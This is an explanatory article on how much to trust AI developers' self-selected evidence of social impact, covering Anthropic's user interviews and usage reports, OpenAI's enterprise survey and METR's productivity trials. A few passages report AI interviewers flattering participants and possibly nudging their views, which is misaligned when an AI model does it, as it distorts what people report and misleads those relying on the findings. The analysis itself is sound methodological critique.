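# How far to trust evidence of AI's social impact that AI developers select themselves

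## What is developer-curated evidence, and who relies on it?

Much of the public evidence about how AI affects people comes from the companies that sell it. AI developers post customers' stories, survey and interview users, and release statistics on what people do with their products. This evidence is developer-curated, meaning that the company that makes the AI system chose the respondents, the measures or which results to publish. The label does not imply dishonesty. Even when a company chooses carefully and reports accurately, its choices affect what readers can learn. Regulators, economists and journalists use this evidence, often because nobody else has comparable data.

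Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for example, reports on interviews with users of its chatbot, Claude. It quotes a freelancer in the United States who credits Claude with piecing together a history, "leading to my proper diagnosis after being misdiagnosed for over 9 years." What does this account show about AI's effect on society?

If the account is accurate, at least one person got the right diagnosis with a chatbot's help. That is hard to confirm, because Anthropic removes identifying details to protect its interviewees and outsiders can't see the medical record. The quote doesn't show how many users followed a chatbot's medical suggestion that turned out to be wrong, or whether the next doctor would have found the illness anyway. The same article quotes another American, who blames Claude for reinforcing a distorted picture of their family and thinks it "should have been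 more critical of me." Both accounts may well be true, but they don't show which experience is more common.

### Four kinds of evidence

Quotes and customer stories are single accounts, usually in the user's own words. They are the simplest form of testimony, meaning what users say about their own experience in quotes, interviews or survey answers.

In a survey-based analysis of AI's economic effects, Anthropic had Claude score users' answers about their productivity from 1 to 7. The mean score was 5.1, which the company describes as "substantially more productive."

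Interviews allow follow-up questions, and software can now conduct them in large numbers. Anthropic tested its automated interviewer on 1,250 professionals before using it on a much larger group. The company decided in advance to interview 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers, so any average across all 1,250 depends on the proportions it chose.

Usage reports are a developer's published statistics on what people do with its product, drawn from conversation logs rather than testimony. Anthropic (2026), for instance, produces some of its measures by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts. OpenAI estimated from its own platform data that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, a figure that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite in the *International AI Safety Report*. Microsoft's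 estimates of AI adoption by country are similar, but they rest largely on data from Windows computers rather than the content of conversations.

Anthropic has published all four kinds, which makes it the easiest developer to examine. This doesn't mean its evidence is weaker than its rivals', because critics have less to examine at companies that publish little. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, found that several leaders were working out what to share while the rest of the field often lagged.

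### The basic terms

The statistical terms are easier to learn from an example outside AI. Suppose a gym has a poster of twelve members who each lost ten kilos. The poster leaves out the denominator, which is the size of the full group from which those members came. Twelve would be remarkable in a group of fifteen but not in a group of 3,000. Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has a given experience, such as the share of last January's joiners who had lost ten kilos by December.

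Now suppose the gym surveys its current members. Its membership list is the sampling frame, the list of people (or, for a usage report, conversations) from which a sample is drawn. The list leaves out anyone who has quit, and those people probably lost less weight than the members who stayed. If the gym just leaves forms at the front desk, it adds self-selection, meaning that members decide for themselves whether to take part. Say 300 of the gym's 3,000 members lost the weight. If 30% of those 300 fill in a form and 5% of the other 2,700 do, the gym collects 90 success stories and 135 other forms. Its survey then finds a success rate of 40% when the true rate is 10%, even though neither the gym nor its members lied.

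The poster and the survey are first-party evidence, because the gym produced them about itself. Third-party evidence would come from someone independent of the gym, such as a university team that phones a random sample of everyone who ever joined. Some arrangements fall in between. In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. The researchers chose their own questions, but they worked through Anthropic's tool, and the company kept a right to review the work on a few grounds, including user privacy and accuracy.

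Of all these terms, the denominator probably confuses the most readers of AI statistics. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for emotional attachment is a share of weekly users. As a share of messages on the same product, it is 0.03%. Figures on emotional support vary even more. According to *What do you want from AI?*, from the newsletter Hybrid Horizons, an Anthropic analysis of June 2025 found that affective conversations made up 2.9% of Claude's traffic. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and a UK government survey in which about a third of respondents had done so in the past year. These figures are compatible because someone who asks a chatbot for comfort twice a year, and for help with spreadsheets every day, counts fully in the British figure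 and barely at all in a share of traffic.

Developers can make it easy to see how they selected their evidence when they want to. For a study of people seeking personal advice, Anthropic reported every step. It sampled one million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and found that roughly 38,000 of those, or about 6%, asked for guidance.

### Where selection enters

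Between the effects of an AI system and a published finding about them, a developer's choices and its users' choices intervene at seven points.

1. Who uses the product. A developer's records cover its own users. Someone who gave up on chatbots after a week, or who lost work to one without ever opening it, is missing.
2. Who gets an invitation. For its largest interview study Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account during one week in December. A company could as easily invite only paying subscribers.
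3. Who answers. Anthropic grants that the people behind its productivity score were active users willing to take a survey, and that they may report larger gains than the average user would.
4. What the company asks. Anthropic's interviewer asked about hopes before it asked about fears. Small differences in a question can move a number a long way, and independent bodies face this too. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) puts the share of American firms using AI to produce goods and services at about 10%, from a Census Bureau survey, and the share with paid AI subscriptions at 45%, from a private index.
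5. How the company classifies the answers. On the productivity scale, 1 meant "less productive", 2 meant "no change", and every number from 3 to 7 meant a larger gain. That is five grades of gain and one of loss, so a worker whom AI slowed slightly and a worker whose projects it wrecked would both score 1. Claude, the product under study, assigned the scores.
6. Which results the company publishes. It sees them before it decides.
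7. Which quotes illustrate the results. In the interview study Claude itself picked out quotes as representative, and staff then checked them for identifying details.

The distortions from these steps compound, but they do not all have to make the developer look better. People who have become dependent on a chatbot open it constantly, so an invitation inside the app is more likely to reach them than to reach someone who uses it once a month. The resulting sample could overstate how common harms are. An outsider usually cannot tell how large the net distortion is, and sometimes cannot tell its direction.

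### Four claims that people run together

A quote or a statistic about AI can support a claim that some effect exists, that it is common, that it is growing, or that AI caused it. Each claim needs different evidence, and writers switch from one to another without noticing.

Testimony is best at showing that something happens at all. One verified case is enough, and selection hardly matters, because a true case stays true however it was found. This applies to critics' evidence as much as to companies'. JCOTS notes that The New York Times documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbot use within a year. Reporters went looking for those cases, so they can't show how often people fall into crisis while using chatbots, but they are enough to show that some people do.

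For a claim about how common something is, the reader needs a denominator and a sampling frame that matches the population in question. A large sample doesn't replace either. In *Anthropic Just Surveyed ~81,000 People About AI*, FLARE Collective (2026), which writes for people who have companion relationships with AI, welcomed the interviews as making patterns in AI companionship visible "at population scale". The group's interest is understandable, but the 80,508 participants were volunteers from one company's user base, so they are a very large sample of the Claude users who wanted to talk.

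Showing that something has grown requires the same measurement at two dates. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs consistent with psychosis or mania, which is 490,000 people out of 700 million weekly users. If the number of users rose to a billion and the rate stayed the same, the count would rise to 700,000. A headline could then truthfully report 210,000 more users with these signs, even though the typical user was no more likely to have them. The same applies to third-party research. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) uses an independent survey, but its claim of an increase still depends on a comparable earlier measurement.

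Causation is the hardest of the four, because it depends on what would have happened without the AI. Perhaps Claude deserves credit in the case of the freelancer, who had spent nine years with the wrong diagnosis, but people who start giving their records to a chatbot are often also pressing their doctors harder. The figure for psychosis and mania could likewise overstate ChatGPT's harm, because people already in crisis may turn to it. Bengio and colleagues report research suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, and they found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition.

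### Who relies on it, and why

The *International AI Safety Report* is probably the most prominent case. Governments set it up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. Its section on human autonomy uses OpenAI's figures for emotional attachment and for psychosis or mania, and turns the latter into the estimate of 490,000 people. It also reproduces a breakdown of what people do with ChatGPT, and its section on labour markets maps adoption by country from Microsoft's data. From the 490,000, Bengio and colleagues conclude only that a non-negligible number of vulnerable people talk to these systems each week. OpenAI's data can support that claim about existence and rough scale if its detection method works. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reported OpenAI's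 caution that such conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure. The article's headline repeats OpenAI's claim that its own safeguards are working, which is a bigger claim and also rests on OpenAI's analysis.

Economists also rely on developers' data. When the Council of Economic Advisers compared countries, it used Anthropic's data to report that Israel and Singapore have the highest use of Claude per head, and Microsoft's to report that AI adoption rises with national income. For American firms, it could use Census Bureau data. Economists seem to use developers' data more for convenience than out of trust, citing it only where no statistical agency has asked the question. Rankings based on one company's product need some care, because people in a country with little Claude use may prefer another chatbot.

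JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, instead built its account of chatbot use mainly on outside surveys, academic studies and journalism. It points to an "information asymmetry" in which technology companies closely guard their data, forcing governments and independent researchers to gather their own, slowly and often indirectly. JCOTS argues that a lack of public data delayed action on social media, and it wants legislation requiring chatbot companies to disclose more.

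Developers hold this advantage because each message to a hosted chatbot passes through the company's servers, which can log it. Survey researchers rely on what people remember and are willing to admit, while the developer can look at what they typed. The developer can also count events too rare for an ordinary survey to measure. In a poll of 2,000 users, a condition affecting 0.07% of them would turn up once or twice. Partnership on AI concludes that companies hosting their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy, and that this information can directly inform public policy. It also finds that the public still does not know how common harms are, despite having more information on AI usage than ever.

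Outside researchers have little to check the companies' numbers against. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the journalist Eileen Guo reports AI researchers' complaint that developers "only release the data they want us to see". One of these researchers, Anka Reuel of Stanford, helped build an alternative, the AI Observatory, which pools conversations that users had agreed to share for earlier research. It holds 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people, spread over 52 models and three years, while Anthropic started with a million conversations for its study of personal advice alone.

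## How do user interviews, surveys and quotes become a published finding?

Anthropic has described most of the steps it took to turn its December 2025 interviews with Claude users into published percentages and quotes.

### From the pop-up to the transcript

Users learned of the study from a pop-up in Claude. Anthropic later wrote that it had invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but its earlier announcement (Anthropic, 2025) required a Free, Pro or Max account at least two weeks old. Anthropic does not offer the interviewer in its business products, so people who used Claude only through an employer's account could not take part.

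Over one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took the interview, in 70 languages. Anthropic does not give a response rate in the main text of its article, which refers readers to an appendix for methods. The rate would help show how strong the self-selection was.

The interviewer is Claude with special instructions. According to Anthropic, researchers set the study's questions and goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then talks to each participant for 10 to 15 minutes, asking everyone the same core questions and composing follow-ups as it goes. For the earlier test on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic put its own hypotheses about each group into Claude's instructions. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), Penn State researchers who run interview studies, complain in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that the company did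 not say what prompts or hypotheses shaped the follow-ups in the larger study.

According to Anthropic, many participants began by talking about productivity and brought up family or free time only after Claude asked what the productivity would make possible. Anthropic interprets the later answer as the underlying hope. That may be right, but if you ask people what they would do with the time they save at work, they will often name something outside work. About 11% of participants were categorized as wanting more time for family, hobbies and rest, and a different follow-up question might have put some of them in another category.

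At least two participants have posted their own transcripts. In *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*, Claude first asks the participant not to share anything private, "such as health details". That is a reasonable request, but it probably kept some medical stories, good and bad, out of the study. Claude then asks what the person last used a chatbot for, and what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, Claude praises an answer about building an app ("I can hear the excitement in how you describe it") just before it asks about concerns. Many human interviewers learn to avoid such encouragement. Two transcripts can't show how often Claude did this, and the participants chose to publish them, so they deserve the same caution as the company's quotes.

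### From transcripts to percentages

Anthropic excluded anyone who did not answer the question about concerns. That makes sense in a study of how hope and fear go together, but it also removes people who quit because they were bored or annoyed, and it is hard to say whether they liked AI more or less than those who stayed.

Claude then sorted the transcripts with classifiers, which are prompts that assign each interview to categories. The best-known result is that 81% of participants said AI had taken a step towards their vision. The question was "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", so one useful afternoon with a chatbot was enough for a yes. The published categories (six kinds of help, plus 18.9% for "AI hasn't delivered") add up to exactly 100%, so Claude counted every answer as a yes or a no, however vague it was. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what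 humans actually want* then called the 81% "a remarkably high fulfilment rate", although participants had only reported a step towards their vision and Anthropic had not claimed that this was fulfilment.

The second headline number is that 67% of people view AI positively. Claude rated the sentiment of each whole transcript from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted scores of 5 and above as positive. Much of each interview was about what the person hoped for, so someone fairly lukewarm about AI could still get a positive score. Anthropic's regional chart, however, appears to overstate negative views. It labels the remaining 33% "negative sentiment", though by Anthropic's own definition that group should include people who scored a neutral 4.

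Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, among answers to a question about ways AI "could be developed" that would go against the person's vision or values. When Anthropic instead counted people who discussed unreliability as a harm anywhere in the interview, it got 37%, and most of them had experienced it themselves. People asked how AI might develop don't naturally think of errors they have already run into, such as a made-up citation. The higher figure is the better guide to how many participants had trouble with errors, although most people who repeat the finding will use the 26.7% from the chart of worries.

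Claude assigned each person one main hope but as many concerns as they raised, 2.3 on average. Comparing the top hope, professional excellence at 18.8%, with the top worry therefore doesn't show that worry is more widespread.

In the appendix to a different study, on emotional conversations, Anthropic reported that human raters agreed with Claude's classifications in 84.3% to 93.9% of cases, depending on the category. Those rates may not carry over to this study's new categories and 70 languages. Errors matter most for rare answers. Suppose that only 2% of participants worried about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and that Claude caught all of them but also wrongly gave that label to 5% of everyone else. The published figure would be about 7%, close to the 6.7% actually published for existential risk. I invented the 5% error rate, and the true share could just as well be higher than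 the published one if Claude missed people.

### What happens to a quote

When Anthropic prepared the quotes for publication, it removed identifying details and the names of other companies' AI products but kept Claude's name. Readers therefore can't tell which competitor's product deserves credit for helping a healthcare worker in a homeless shelter plan a business, or blame for not admitting a mistake until an employee in Brazil sent it photos.

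Some quotes are shorter than what the person wrote. Anthropic's article twice prints an Indian lawyer's account of learning to read Shakespeare with AI, and one version drops a clause about the English feeling too hard, without marking the cut. That edit is harmless, but The Next Web changed the account more. The lawyer had read 15 pages of *Hamlet* after getting paragraphs translated into simple English. The Next Web's opening says the lawyer "for the first time in her life, read Shakespeare without flinching."

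The same opening describes a Ukrainian soldier, sleepless under shelling, who began teaching himself something new. Anthropic's article mentions no such person. It quotes a soldier who said that "AI friends" pulled him back to life and a solo entrepreneur in a war zone who coped with the nights by learning, and the journalist seems to have merged the two. Anyone using a published quote as evidence should check it against at least the developer's page, and preferably a transcript.

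### Objections to the method, and Anthropic's answers

Besides objecting to the missing prompts, Cotter and colleagues argue that an interviewer's own background affects what people will tell them, that good interviewers reflect on this and report it, and that Claude can do neither. In Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Cotter says Anthropic's framing seemed to "misunderstand (or misconstrue)" what qualitative research is. Their argument is a strong objection to calling the project the largest qualitative study ever. It is a weaker objection to a plain count, such as the share of people who mention errors, because a count doesn't require an interviewer with personal experience of things like poverty or illness.

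Experiments on AI interviewers are still few. *Can AI interview?* (2026) reports a randomized comparison of AI-led and human-led chat interviews with 41 people, and its authors knew of no earlier systematic study that directly compared their quality. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* reports an experiment in which people's views on immigration and tariffs became slightly more polarized, with shifts of 0.064 and 0.045, after an AI interviewer asked them to justify their answers. Claude asked 80,508 people to imagine the best thing AI could do for them and then rated how they felt about AI, so the interviews could plausibly have pushed their views slightly in one direction.

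Anthropic concedes that its participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and that asking about hopes first may have led them to dwell on the positive. But it argues that the order of questions can't explain everything. People who mentioned a benefit were 1.6 to 3.0 times as likely to mention the matching harm, depending on which of five pairs of benefits and harms was measured. Anthropic argues that these links would have been roughly equal if the interview itself had created them.

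That is a fair point about the links, but talkative people may also mention more of everything, especially on topics where they have stories to tell. It doesn't make the 81% or the 67% more reliable, because those figures depend directly on who answered and what Claude asked them first.

Anthropic published the transcripts of its 1,250 test interviews, with the participants' consent. For interviews completed after 23 March 2026, it says it may share responses with outside researchers or journalists. It also says it may combine responses with summaries of the person's Claude use, which would let researchers compare what people say with how they use Claude.

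### Measuring productivity without asking about it

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reuses the same interviews to study work. The interviewer had not asked directly about many of the things the analysts wanted to know, so Claude inferred people's occupations, career stages and productivity gains from what they mentioned. On the seven-point productivity scale, Claude gave a 5 to someone who said a task took half the usual time, and a 2 (no change) to someone who needed several passes to get AI to fix website code.

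The average productivity score of 5.1 presumably covers only the respondents Claude could score. About 42% gave no clear indication about productivity, 3% described no gain or a loss, and the remaining 55% or so described a gain. The 42% are probably not a random sample of respondents, since people who have noticed no difference at work have little reason to mention it.

The analysts rated speed on a balanced scale, unlike productivity, with 1 meaning much slower, 4 no change and 7 much faster. Using this scale, they found that people whom AI had slowed down were unusually worried about their jobs. Some were artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work but feared it would flood their field.

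Anthropic said that structured surveys should confirm these results. In April 2026 it launched one, the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, to ask people how AI is changing their work, and it has since reported the first findings (Anthropic, 2026).

### Asking the American public instead

Anthropic has also surveyed people who don't use its product. For the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov drew them from its online panel, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education and ethnicity, and the results were weighted to match the population. The reported national margin of error, 0.6 percentage points, covers only chance variation, not the ways people who join survey panels differ from people who don't.

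In the survey, 64% of Americans worried about jobs, compared with 22% of Claude users in the interviews. Part of the gap comes from who took part. In the survey, 54% of people who used AI daily at work worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used AI. But 54% is still more than double the 24.6% that Anthropic found among its North American interviewees.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. Survey respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them and rated each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted every answer above the lowest point as worried, so the 64% includes people who worry only a little when reminded. Interviewees had to think of job loss unprompted, and the 22% therefore leaves out people who would have agreed if Claude had raised it. A journalist who quotes either figure should say which question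 produced it.

Only 15% of respondents to the Public Record trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest score of any institution listed. It counts in Anthropic's favour that it published this result. Publishing the finding that 71% want government involved in AI counts for less, because the company was promoting its own proposals for mandatory safety testing and cites them in the same article. YouGov handled the sampling, but Anthropic chose the questions and decided what to publish.

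### OpenAI's 40 to 60 minutes a day

OpenAI's best-known figure on benefits at work comes from a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises. *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) says that users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations, say AI saves them 40 to 60 minutes per active day. OpenAI has more than a million business customers, and it doesn't say how it chose the enterprises, when it ran the survey, how many workers declined or what exactly it asked.

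The survey question behind a chart in OpenAI's enterprise report can probably be identified. In July 2025 OpenAI gave its customers a questionnaire to send to their own staff, the *Impact survey template* (2025). It includes the question "On average, how many hours per week do you estimate ChatGPT helps you save", with answers of 0 hours, "less than 2", "2–5", "5–10" and "more than 10". The chart uses the same bands but lacks the template's option for people whose work now takes longer. OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in Admin Console* shows that the current survey inside ChatGPT still includes the same question.

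If this was the question, OpenAI would have had to convert weekly bands into daily minutes. Someone who uses ChatGPT five days a week and ticks "2–5 hours" has saved between 24 and 60 minutes a day, so choosing a single number requires an assumption. The figure is also per active day, so a worker who opens ChatGPT on two days a week and saves an hour each time counts as saving 60 minutes, but saves two hours a week rather than five.

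These qualifications soon disappeared. OpenAI's summary says "per day", and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) presents workers' estimates as a finding about what AI does. OpenAI is more careful with administrators. Its *Workspace analytics for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* says its survey results are for "directional analysis" and do not measure causal return on investment. The analytics tool also shows each customer what share of its staff responded, so OpenAI could easily calculate a response rate.

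In the same report, workers who said in the survey that they saved more than ten hours a week used eight times as many credits (OpenAI's unit for metering advanced features) as workers who said they saved none. OpenAI takes this as a sign that benefits grow with depth of use. It might be, but people who find a tool useful also use it more, and that alone could produce the same pattern.

OpenAI now sends the survey 120 and 240 days after a customer sets up its workspace, and says this timing is meant to capture the impact once teams have settled in. A firm that dropped ChatGPT in the first 120 days would never receive the survey. If OpenAI followed a similar schedule in 2025, the figure covers only customers that stayed long enough to be surveyed.

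### Checking reported gains against the clock

All of these figures depend on people being able to tell how much AI helps them. Anthropic had an early reason to doubt this. In its test on professionals, 65% said AI mainly augmented their work, meaning that it worked alongside them, but its analysis of Claude conversations classified only 47% of tasks as augmentation. The mismatch doesn't prove that people misjudge AI's role, because one figure is a share of people and the other a share of tasks, and Anthropic lists several other possible explanations.

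Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption much more directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They work at METR, the non-profit that also took part in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each of the 246 tasks, and the programmers recorded their screens. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

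Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40%.

Those tools are long out of date, and sixteen experts working on code they knew intimately are hard for any assistant to help. We can therefore learn little from the trial about what AI does for a marketing department in late 2026. The size of the programmers' mistake should carry over better. They had done similar tasks with and without AI within a few months and still got the direction of the effect wrong. An office worker answering OpenAI's survey usually has no AI-free tasks to compare with. ChatGPT may still save that worker time, and for drafting routine emails the estimate may well be about right or even too low. But the reported 40 to 60 minutes is good evidence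 that people feel helped and weak evidence of how much time they save.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but it also had a selection problem. METR (2026) estimates that developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

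METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains that the experiment's data give an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps. One developer admitted to leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, because they might be randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI. If developers held back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment understates the benefit, and METR says the true speedup could be much higher among the people and tasks that dropped out.

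Some developers report very large gains, but METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable. It still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. METR bases this belief on conversations with the participants, and the experiment itself adds "only very weak evidence" about the size of the increase, according to a passage from METR quoted in the blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

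## What can a usage report show about social impact?

The programmers in METR's trial were wrong about whether AI had sped them up. Usage reports avoid that kind of error because they don't depend on anyone's memory. But the conversations they summarize are private, and there are far too many for anyone to read, so developers have a model read them and then publish only totals, losing some information at each step.

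### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic's system for this is Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Clio*, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works now.

A usage report starts with a random sample of conversations. For its first broad picture of what people do with Claude, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from eight days in October 2024, all from Free and Pro accounts rather than employers' accounts. Each conversation counted once, so someone who opened twenty chats a day had twenty times the weight of someone who opened one. For a comparison between languages, Anthropic sampled Claude's replies instead and kept the conversations they belonged to, which favours long conversations. Neither method is wrong, but neither shows what share of people do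 a given thing with Claude.

Next, Claude reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions written by researchers, such as what task the user is working on. Some questions have set answers, which the software counts. For open questions, the 2024 instructions limited Claude to two sentences without names or other identifying details. The answers leave out whatever the researchers didn't ask about. If a man wants help with a spreadsheet and mentions that he has hardly slept since losing his job, the answer about his task will probably be about the spreadsheet.

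A badly worded question can also produce false findings. Anthropic warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. In its hypothetical example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit down and therefore dislikes running.

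Software then turns each open answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings end up close together, and groups them into clusters. Claude writes a title and description for each cluster from a sample of the answers, without going back to the conversations, so the published description is a summary of summaries. The boundaries between clusters are partly arbitrary. Anthropic says that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and recommends questions with set answers for measuring how common something is. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

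Cluster titles often sound worse than the conversations inside them. The instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly, which helps staff find abuse, but Claude may title ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Critics of AI companies who quote these titles as findings would be relying on unrepresentative evidence, as a company does when it quotes its happiest customers.

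### Where rare harms disappear

The system then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, or merges it with others, and a model removes clusters whose descriptions still contain private information. The minimum size protects privacy, since a cluster of four people with the same unusual illness could expose all four, but it also hides rare harms.

Suppose that in one conversation out of every 10,000, a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A sample of 250,000 conversations should contain about 25 of these. If a cluster needed at least 50 conversations to be published, these could not form one. They would be left out of the report or grouped into a larger cluster with a title like "answer questions about medication". On a service with 100 million conversations a week, that rate would produce 10,000 such conversations a week. These numbers are invented,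 but Tamkin and colleagues say their system is not useful for finding rare patterns, however serious, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

This blind spot will probably grow. Anthropic hired no one to read the conversations, but it asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from published clusters. They couldn't, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which would protect privacy better but make uncommon harms harder to find.

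Developers can partly get around this problem by analysing more conversations. The 2024 paper put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so ten million would have cost about $4,900, and the invented medicine problem would show up in roughly 1,000 of them. Developers can also search for a particular harm. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations related to politics and clustered only those. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania also came from looking for those signs.

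Anthropic switches the minimums off for its own safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The company can therefore see rare harms that cannot appear in its published clusters.

### Who checks Claude's reading

When researchers use Anthropic Insights, nobody reads the underlying conversations, so nobody notices when Claude misunderstands one. Anthropic did test the method by hand in 2024. Staff read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by the company's safety systems, and compared each with Claude's summary. They judged the summaries accurate for 98% of the flagged conversations and 93% of the random ones. The random sample had only 100 conversations, so the true figure for it could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

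Tamkin and colleagues also ran the system on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude had written on known topics. It sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 categories. On a second artificial set, about harmful topics such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute much of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which probably affected both how it wrote the conversations and how it sorted them, so the real figure might be somewhat higher than 84%. Still, the system was less accurate on the kind of material that matters most in a study of harm, and real users write less tidily than Claude does.

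Those tests covered only the topic of a conversation. Anthropic says nobody should cite them to support clusters about how Claude behaved or how a user felt, but questions about social impact are very often about those things. For its study of emotional conversations, the company compared Claude's classifications with those of human raters. Each new question needs a check like that, and outsiders can't do it because Anthropic kept the conversations on its own servers even in its pilot with outside researchers.

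### Claude users and ChatGPT users

Anthropic publishes its best-known usage statistics in the Economic Index, a series of reports that began with how people use Claude for work. Anthropic connects chats with jobs by matching the chats to O\*NET, an American database of the tasks involved in each occupation. Anthropic last updated the index's main page on 26 June 2026, so the latest edition appears to be from that month.

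The closest equivalent from OpenAI is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by company staff and academics. It classifies messages automatically and tracks the product from its launch to July 2025, when around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The sample held about 1.1 million conversations, and none of the researchers saw what users had written, according to Harvard's HBS AI Institute.

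| | Economic Index, June 2026 edition | *How People Use ChatGPT* |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use | Claude chat and Cowork (a product for longer tasks), with some figures for Claude Code and for software that connects directly to Claude | Logged-in adults on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans |
| Left out | Software that reaches Claude through another company | Business and education accounts, under-18s, logged-out users |
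| Period | Spring 2026, sampled every day | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Main unit | Conversations | Messages |
| Use outside work | Personal: about 35% on weekdays, just under 50% at weekends | Not work-related: over 70% |
| Kinds of use | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% | Asking 49%, doing 40%, expressing 11% |

The last row shows how little the categories have in common. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* uses "Doing" to mean asking ChatGPT to carry out a task, which would include most of what Anthropic counts as documents and reports, and much else.

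People probably do use ChatGPT more for personal matters and Claude more for work, but the difference between the two companies' figures is a poor measure of how much. OpenAI left out business accounts, which are presumably used mostly for work. It also counted messages, whereas Anthropic counted conversations. If someone sends one message about a contract in one chat and nine about a holiday in another, half of their conversations are personal but 90% of their messages are. Anthropic also has a separate category for coursework, while OpenAI's split between work and everything else probably counts most homework as non-work.

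Even within the Economic Index, the share of Claude's use that counts as programming can depend on the categories. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares the two companies' reports, puts computer and mathematical tasks at 35% of Claude.ai conversations in the February 2026 sample. In the June edition, code and technical work made up only about a sixth of what Claude produced in chat and Cowork. Some of that gap may reflect a real change, such as programmers moving to Claude Code. But the first figure is based on the task and the second on what Claude produced, so if someone asks why a program crashes and gets an explanation, the chat counts as programming only in the first.

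*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* points out that neither company estimated how much of the traffic was political. Their reports therefore can't help determine whether chatbots are affecting elections.

OpenAI also concluded more than its data can support. *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's summary of the paper, describes "economic value being created" through personal and professional use. The logs of requests and replies show that very many people ask for help with writing. It is reasonable to infer that the help is worth something to them, but the logs don't show how much value it creates or who ends up with it.

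Google published its first study of this kind, ATLAS, in July 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* that it draws on 15 million conversations in more than 150 countries. The conversations come from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine and software built on Gemini. People who type a question into a search engine may want something quite different from people who open a chatbot, so ATLAS describes yet another population.

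### What a filter for work takes out

A developer that wants to study jobs has to filter out chats unrelated to work. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which tries to build an index like Anthropic's with openly available models, uses a model to decide whether the request in each chat is "occupationally relevant", a category that includes professional tasks and career activities. Some requests are hard to classify, such as a nurse asking how to sleep after a night shift or a woman asking for advice about a boss who keeps touching her.

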